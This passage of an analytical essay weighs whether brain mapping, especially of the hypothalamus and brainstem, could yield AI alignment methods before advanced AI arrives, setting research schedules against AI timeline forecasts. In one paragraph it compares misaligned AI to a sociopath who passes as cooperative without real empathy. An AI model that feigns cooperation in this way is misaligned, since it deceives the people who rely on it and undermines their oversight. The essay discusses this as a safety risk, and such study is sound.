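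The plan that Marblestone and Payne put to Congress is weakest on this point. It schedules a complete map of a male mouse by the end of the second year, the labelling of reward circuits in the third, and a public hackathon in the fourth, where invited alignment researchers would search the maps for useful circuits. One hackathon is not much to plan for what is probably the hardest step. The plan also includes no human tissue, although Byrnes has "serious concerns" that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees. Marblestone told Patel that he would also like to map a human steering subsystem. That would be much cheaper than mapping a whole human brain and more relevant than mapping a fourth or fifth small mammal.

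The AI systems that matter may also turn out not to resemble brains. Byrnes expects large language models to reach a plateau, after which developers will turn to systems that learn continuously, as brains do. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if language models turn out to be enough, the theory has little to offer AI safety. Yet he and Payne promised Congress a template for building social circuits into frontier models, which today are mostly language models. These positions are in tension but compatible, because developers already train language models with rewards and might borrow a richer set of rewards from the brain. But language models have advanced enormously since Byrnes wrote in 2023, so his prediction of a plateau looks weaker than it did then.

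Part of the theory could be tested now, without a connectome. Researchers could give a small artificial agent a few innate reactions and a set of learned predictors, and see whether it comes to value things its designers never listed. If it doesn't, a map of a vole's brain is unlikely to show that the idea is right. If it does, brain mappers should know better what to look for. So far this route has not changed the safety of any AI system either.

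### The worm objection

Biologists have had the connectome of the worm's 302 neurons for 40 years and still cannot turn it into a convincing simulation of a worm. Some argue that a map of 70 million neurons will therefore not explain much.

The underlying problem is that one wiring diagram is compatible with many kinds of behaviour. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each multiplies the signal it passes on by a strength *w*. After one trip round the loop, the signal is *w*² times its original size. With the same diagram, the signal falls to 81 percent and soon fades if *w* is 0.9, but grows by 21 percent on every trip until something stops it if *w* is 1.1.

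Minnick and colleagues ran into this problem when simulating the fly. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the cells in one part of the mushroom body. In the simulation, it activated 68 percent, and they stayed active after the odour had gone. To fix this, the team had to reduce one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength. The software that predicts each neuron's transmitter had also misclassified a pair of important cells, so they excited their neighbours in the model instead of inhibiting them as they do in the fly. The map contains only chemical synapses, so the escape pathway failed until the team added an electrical connection by hand.

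Most of the simulated fly worked despite these gaps, so the worm may be an unusually hard case. Signalling outside synapses causes much of the trouble in the worm, but Mineault and colleagues note that nobody knows how much it matters in larger animals. Recordings can supply the missing connection strengths, and so can training a model on a task, which is how the gaps in the 2024 vision model were filled.

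But the repairs to the fly simulation relied on decades of earlier experiments. The team knew that 68 percent was wrong because other scientists had measured the right figure. Earlier experiments had also shown what the two misread cells do. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a naked mole-rat's hypothalamus, so a simulation of it could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

The objection matters less for the search for social circuits, which needs only a rough account of which signals exist and what triggers them. But chemistry still matters there, and Byrnes wants any map of the hypothalamus to show neuropeptides, the small signalling molecules that neurons release, and the receptors that detect them. This is a good argument for the light-microscope methods of E11 Bio and its rivals, which can label molecules. For alignment research, that ability may matter more than the methods' lower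 price.

### Whether it would also make AI more capable

Knowing how brains learn could make AI safer, but it could just as easily make AI more powerful, which would leave less time to solve alignment. Mineault and colleagues say they preferred proposals that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

Byrnes replies more specifically that a map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, much like the trained parameters of a neural network, and reveals little about the algorithm that did the learning. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, researchers want to understand the innate circuits themselves. Faster connectomics should therefore help safety more than capabilities. Byrnes hopes that scientists will understand the steering subsystem long before the cortex, and complains that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for AI are working on the learning side.

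Marblestone's case for connectomes undercuts this reply. He told Patel that a connectome would provide a huge number of constraints on theories of how the brain learns, including whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, the method behind today's AI. Patel suggested that he offer AI companies a project that would help with safety and explain how AI works. Marblestone answered that he had tried a little, seven or eight years earlier, and that there might be more interest now. The project would achieve less than Patel suggested if Byrnes is right about the cortex, but if Marblestone is right, connectomics would help AI capabilities more than Byrnes thinks.

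Other neuroscientists explicitly aim to make AI more capable. In August 2025, about 70 researchers and officials attended a workshop organized by the NSF. The resulting paper, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), sets out an agenda for making AI better at acting in the physical world, learning flexibly and using less energy and data. Anthony Zador is also an author of the safety roadmap. The two agendas overlap, since a system that copes better with surprises is more robust. But a system that keeps learning after its release is harder to test beforehand.

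Funders have most control over this risk through their choice of brain region. A funder who accepted Byrnes's argument would start with the hypothalamus and brainstem, but current projects mostly study other regions. MICrONS mapped visual cortex. The two NIH mouse centres are working on the hippocampus and on a loop through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus, nearly all of which Byrnes and Marblestone count as part of the learning subsystem.

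The problem is worst for whole-brain simulation. Byrnes expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to simulate it could also build a brainlike AI that doesn't copy a particular person, and that somebody would probably do this before anyone simulated a whole brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes such research but accepts that connectomics may do more good than harm if nobody uses it to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm.

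Brain maps have not yet done much for AI capabilities. MICrONS was meant to improve machine learning and has not visibly done so. That is reassuring, but it is also evidence against the hoped-for safety benefits. People who think brain maps are too hard to use to make AI more capable need a reason to expect that using them to make AI safer will be easier. Byrnes offers one, that innate circuits are easier to read from wiring than learned ones, but nobody has tested this claim on a mammal.

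### Whether brains are a safe model

Humans are a questionable model for safe behaviour because they harm one another. The roadmap proposes copying only the brain's useful properties. This works well for vision, where everyone can agree on what counts as an improvement, but not for a simulation of a whole person, which would copy everything. Even simulating a carefully chosen person wouldn't guarantee safe behaviour, since identical twins can lead very different lives.

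For social motives, the answer works only if researchers can tell the circuits for kindness from those for rivalry, and the two may share parts. Marblestone's own examples show how hard this could be. In Asterisk, he writes that humans learn social deception because of the steering subsystem. Sociopaths also have human brains, and he and Payne use a sociopath, who passes as cooperative but has no real empathy, to illustrate the danger of misaligned AI.

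Their best answer is to compare species. If a circuit appears in the monogamous prairie vole but not in the territorial tree shrew, it may be involved in bonding. However, the plan covers only one animal of each species apart from the mouse, and any two species differ in many ways. The comparison would produce a long list of candidate circuits, which scientists would have to test one at a time in living animals.

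A superintelligence would also be far more powerful than people, whereas human kindness developed among creatures of roughly equal strength, who could punish those who behaved badly. Marblestone accepts that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence. The most promising exception to kindness among equals is the maternal instinct, suggested by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, through which a helpless baby influences a far more capable adult. Parental care would make a good first target because biologists can study it in mice. But mouse mothers sometimes kill their pups, and anyone who copied the circuit would need to know why.

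## Would the results arrive in time?

Even if biologists worked out why a mouse mother usually cares for her pups and sometimes kills them, AI developers would need the answer before they had built the systems that matter most. Five stages lie between a research grant and a safer AI system:

1. Engineers get the tools ready.
2. Teams collect the data, whether a wiring map, recordings or both.
3. Scientists understand the data well enough to state a finding.
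4. AI researchers turn the finding into a method that works on an AI system.
5. Developers adopt the method in the models they release.

An FRO mainly shortens the first stage, while a large programme mainly shortens the second because it can pay for dozens of microscopes at once. The two overlap a little, since E11 Bio collects some data and BRAIN CONNECTS pays for tools, but neither shortens the last three stages much. The third stage is an open research question, which Convergent's test for an FRO rules out. A programme can help scientists compare maps by setting common standards, but they would still have to work out what the maps mean.

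The fifth stage could be quick, because developers train new models often and a method that plainly worked might spread within months. Participants in a May 2024 workshop in Berkeley on brain research for AI safety were less sure. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that they saw mainstream developers' indifference as a risk and thought that consistent use of a method might require enforcement.

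### A worked case

Suppose, purely for illustration, that data collection takes 15 years and the other stages take 10 in total: three for tools, four for understanding, two for the AI method and one for adoption. If a new organization made data collection three times faster, that stage would take five years and the total would fall from 25 years to 15, making the whole process 1.67 times faster.

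In general, if data collection takes up a share *f* of the total and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Here *f* is 0.6. Even if the data appeared instantly, the process would be only 2.5 times faster, because the other ten years would remain.

The total time falls if the stages overlap, because scientists can start analysing the first pieces of a map while microscopes are still imaging the rest. Suppose they do the first three-quarters of their analysis this way. The later stages might also take less time, for instance because AI systems do much of the work. The table uses half the original time for those stages.

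| Case | Tools | Data | Understanding | AI method | Adoption | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Faster data | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Faster data, early analysis | 3 | 5 | 1 after the data | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Faster data, last three stages halved | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| All of these | 3 | 5 | 0.5 after the data | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

Without the faster data, the total would still be 20 years even with early analysis and shorter later stages. So the faster data always saves ten years, but those ten years are a larger share of the total when the other stages are short.

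Analysis can realistically overlap with mapping. Payne cites three studies that used the fly's wiring to analyse or simulate its brain. All three came out in the same volume of *Nature* as the finished wiring diagram, so the biologists evidently started before the last corrections were made. But their findings were about flies. The MICrONS data went online in 2021, and five years later nobody has used them to build a visibly better AI system, so four years to understand a mammal's brain and two to build a method may be too few.

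Halving the later stages is harder to count on. AI is good at speeding up work with a clear right answer, such as deciding whether two fragments belong to one neuron. Researchers working out which circuit makes a vole loyal to its mate have no known answers to check against, and they still have to test their guesses by experimenting on voles.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best recent evidence on how soon AI might do all research work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results, reporting that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck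 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks later, covers public models, which METR could test for itself. It also reports fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research, and says this progress is increasingly hard to measure.

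METR's estimate led one well-known group of forecasters to change their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could have the world's best people instead. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

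They used several methods, which gave central dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use figures from the same company. The group's dates have also moved a long way in three months, and they could move back. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Their most aggressive forecast at that time gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that they now infer from METR's work.

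At the slow end of the forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May. The median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median date for superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, is 2047.

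Part of the gap comes from how the panel's question was worded. The panel's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals at almost every task in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of a person. Panellists also had to predict when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. An AI that could replace the researchers at one AI company would meet Lifland and colleagues' definition years before it met the panel's.

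Even so, the panel's forecasts were probably too slow. Its median expert also predicted that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the last 18 months and found the same bias more widely. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly.

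A date within the next few years therefore looks much more likely than the panel's median implies. The case for 2027 specifically depends heavily on one study, and most of that study's key evidence is secret.

### Setting the dates side by side

Brain mappers' own target dates are later than 2027, and most cover only the second stage. To allow for overruns, the table below also shows each plan taking 1.8 times as long, because MICrONS, a five-year programme, took nine years to produce its main papers. This is a crude correction based on one project, and it is pessimistic because the MICrONS data came out roughly on time. The last column adds the seven years that the worked case allows for understanding, the AI method and adoption.

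| Plan | Data, on target | Data, 1.8 times as long | Method in AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's two mouse centres (up to 10 cubic millimetres each) | 2028 | 2032 | 2035–2039 |
| Payne's whole mouse map | end of 2029 | end of 2033 | 2036–2040 |
| Mouse map, according to the workshop group in Rao | 2026–2029 | 2028–2033 | 2033–2040 |
| BRAIN CONNECTS whole mouse map (unfunded) | 2033 | 2041 | 2040–2048 |
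| Wellcome's estimate for a mouse map | 2033–2038 | 2041–2050 | 2040–2057 |

If E11 Bio's tenfold yearly growth began today, its map would be ready in the second half of 2031, between the two dates in the table.

None of these plans produces a usable method by 2027 or 2028, and none is likely to produce even a whole mouse map by then. The most favourable case combines E11 Bio's original schedule with early analysis and halved later stages, leaving two years between the finished map and a method in use. The method would then be in use by the end of 2031, about four years after the date Lifland and colleagues expect. Nearly every row of the table gives a date before the expert panel's median of 2050.

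Payne's own estimate was slightly more optimistic than the table's. He told the workshop that connectomics could yield results for AI alignment within a decade, by about 2034.

Simulating a human brain would take longer still. One table in the workshop document gives about ten years to develop the technology and another five to build the first simulation, which would mean 2039, but the summary list gives ten years in all. Estimates for a cheaper human simulation, trained on recordings and behaviour, also differ within the document, from seven years in one place to as many as 20 in another. The participants offered these as ballpark figures, and some of them work on the projects they were estimating, so the dates are best read as hopes.

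### Starting everything at once

Mineault and colleagues want researchers to pursue the roadmap's routes in parallel, starting immediately. Their main reasons are that progress on one route helps the others and that the opportunity to influence AI may not last.

Uncertainty about the date strengthens their case. A fairly pessimistic funder might give three-quarters of its weight to the forecast for 2027 and a quarter to the expert panel. The panel's figures imply roughly a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2039 (a quarter of an 80 percent chance), and so an 80 percent chance that it does not. That funder should still see about a one-in-five chance that a method ready in 2039 would be in time. This must then be multiplied by the chance that brain data yield anything useful for alignment, for which the evidence is thin. The resulting probability is small, but a brain-mapping project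 also costs little compared with what companies spend on AI.

A second argument applies even if the fast forecasts are right. AI systems doing the research could finish the third and fourth stages quickly, but they would still need experiments to produce brain data. A mouse needs three weeks to make its protein barcodes, and every round of staining takes days. On this view, humans should start collecting data now so that it is ready when AI systems are capable of interpreting it. FROs and large programmes would then be working on the right stages.

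But those systems would have to be trustworthy, and Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If people can't trust the system, they would have to check its findings about how to make AI safe, and that could be slow. They might also have very little time, since superintelligence arrives in about a year in one of the simple models the group used.

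The parallel plan includes quicker projects, but the quickest doesn't need a new brain map. A workshop group proposed building artificial agents that have to keep their own internal state in balance, as an animal regulates its temperature. The agents would also keep a simplified model of their own attention, an idea inspired by a theory of human awareness. Diogo de Lucena of the company AE Studio told the workshop that networks trained to model themselves become simpler, which may make them easier for others to predict and cooperate with. The group asked for $1 million and three years, which would include building a benchmark for how well agents treat one another. A team that started in January could finish by the end of 2029. That is later than 2027, but it matches Payne's target date for the map alone, and the project would cost far less.

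### Mapping only the circuits for motivation

Mapping only the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, would save time. Byrnes expects to find some of the most relevant insights for alignment there, as does Marblestone, writing in Asterisk. The hypothalamus is a few percent of a mouse's brain. If the useful circuits are there, it makes little sense to map the other 95 percent or so first.

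How much time a partial map saves depends on how fast mapping capacity grows. A region of 10 cubic millimetres is a fiftieth of a mouse brain. If E11 Bio's capacity grew tenfold every year from today, the region would be ready at the end of 2029 and the whole brain less than two years later, because most of the tissue would be imaged in the final months. If capacity stayed at 2 cubic millimetres a year, the pace that each NIH centre is aiming for, the region would take five years and the whole brain 250. A partial map is therefore useful mainly if capacity does not grow exponentially, and the volumes that E11 Bio has released have not grown so far.

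In the worked case, cutting data collection to two years shortens the total from 15 years to 12. The total could fall further if innate circuits are also easier to interpret, as Byrnes believes.

Mapping only the steering subsystem would also fit his wish, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, that scientists leave the cortex until later.

The main weakness, which all small maps share, is that long axons leave the block, so researchers would need at least a coarse map of the rest of the brain. Including the brainstem would also add a lot of tissue, and nobody has started the work yet. Even Marblestone and Payne's plan begins with a whole brain and leaves the reward circuits until the third year. Mapping the reward circuits first would be better for anyone who expects AI to move fast.

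### Mapping brains for a world with slower AI

A third view is that brain mapping is useful mainly if AI takes longer to arrive. Marblestone came close to this view when he conceded to Patel that the work would not be very relevant if transformative AI came in 2027. AI could take longer because progress stalls or because governments and companies decide to slow down.

The second possibility is less remote than it was a year ago. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down how fast it improves its models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. The same day, Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI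 guardrails*) reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and largest part of building a model. Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

These delays are far too short for brain research. If the superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, its arrival would have to be delayed by four years for a mouse map to be ready in time on the most favourable schedule, and by about nine to thirteen years on the schedules for E11 Bio in the table. So far, one company has announced a delay of weeks or months.

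Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is the right timescale for brain-mapping programmes. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the slowdown would probably need an international agreement, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to negotiate one. Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

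Brain mapping fits Lifland's argument unusually well, although the argument is not about neuroscience. A long pause would be worth little if alignment researchers had no slow work to do during it, and they could not complete a ten-year map without one. Existing AI models would presumably stay available to trace neurons and check the results. Waiting for the agreement before starting would be unwise, because a team that already had working gels, antibodies and microscopes on the first day of a pause could skip most of the tools stage. Modest funding for E11 Bio or its rivals now would therefore save several years later.

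Whole-brain simulation depends on a slowdown in AI development more than any other route does. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that people who worry about AI risk had traditionally seen brain emulation before AGI as "desirable but unrealistic". A pause that lasted until the 2040s might make it realistic, but very few people propose one that long.

### Leaving AI out of it

If the results arrive too late to help with AI safety, their medical value can still justify the work. The NIH already presents BRAIN CONNECTS more or less on medical grounds, although it takes no position on AI timelines.

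The medical case's greatest strength is that it has no deadline. A mouse connectome finished in 2035 would be about as useful to someone studying autism or epilepsy as one finished in 2031. The medical uses listed in Payne's roadmap include finding abnormal wiring in diseased brains, screening for treatments that restore healthy connections, and guiding brain implants. Mineault and colleagues treat medicine as a fallback, and expect neuroscience to benefit even if AI safety gains much less than they hope.

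The fallback would fund a different project, though. Payne writes that understanding disease requires comparing many connectomes, from healthy and sick brains at several stages of development, so the cost of each map matters more than how soon the first one arrives. A medical funder would have little reason to map a naked mole-rat's social circuits but good reason to map mice with mutations linked to human disorders. It would also want human tissue, which PRISM cannot label.

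Donors who care mainly about AI safety should therefore not count the medical benefits as a reason for their grants unless they would have paid for those benefits anyway. If medicine is the only remaining justification, the NIH and Wellcome are better able than these donors to compare the value of a connectome with that of other research on brain disease.

Fast AI progress would complicate even this case. If AI can do all research work by 2028, it may find treatments without a connectome. Or it may have too little brain data, which would make a map more valuable than it is now.

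### The facts that would settle it

Much of the disagreement depends on whether today's language models lead directly to AI that can do everything. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that they do not, and that their high scores on knowledge tests hide large gaps in their ability to plan and act independently over long periods. METR's findings are evidence against his view but don't settle the question, because much of METR's evidence about Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers.

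If Byrnes is right, AI will take longer to arrive and the systems that eventually matter will work more like brains, so brain research would have more time and more to offer. If he is wrong, it would have neither advantage. This strengthens the case for mapping, because the results would be most useful in the same scenarios in which they arrive in time. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 can therefore still think the work worth funding, as long as they give Byrnes a reasonable chance of being right.

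If the leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues' forecast will have been wrong, and the schedules in the table will look more relevant. The partial-map strategy will be tested in August 2028, when the two NIH centres are due to finish. If either has mapped 10 cubic millimetres by then, another team could repeat the work in the hypothalamus with existing methods.

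Researchers could start testing now, at little cost, whether AI can shorten the third stage. The MICrONS wiring and recordings are public, as are both fly maps. A laboratory could give these data to the best current AI systems, ask for a principle that improves a machine-learning model, and test the answers against ideas produced without any brain data. A useful result would greatly strengthen the case for collecting more data quickly. If the systems found nothing, faster microscopes would mostly produce maps that go uninterpreted for years.
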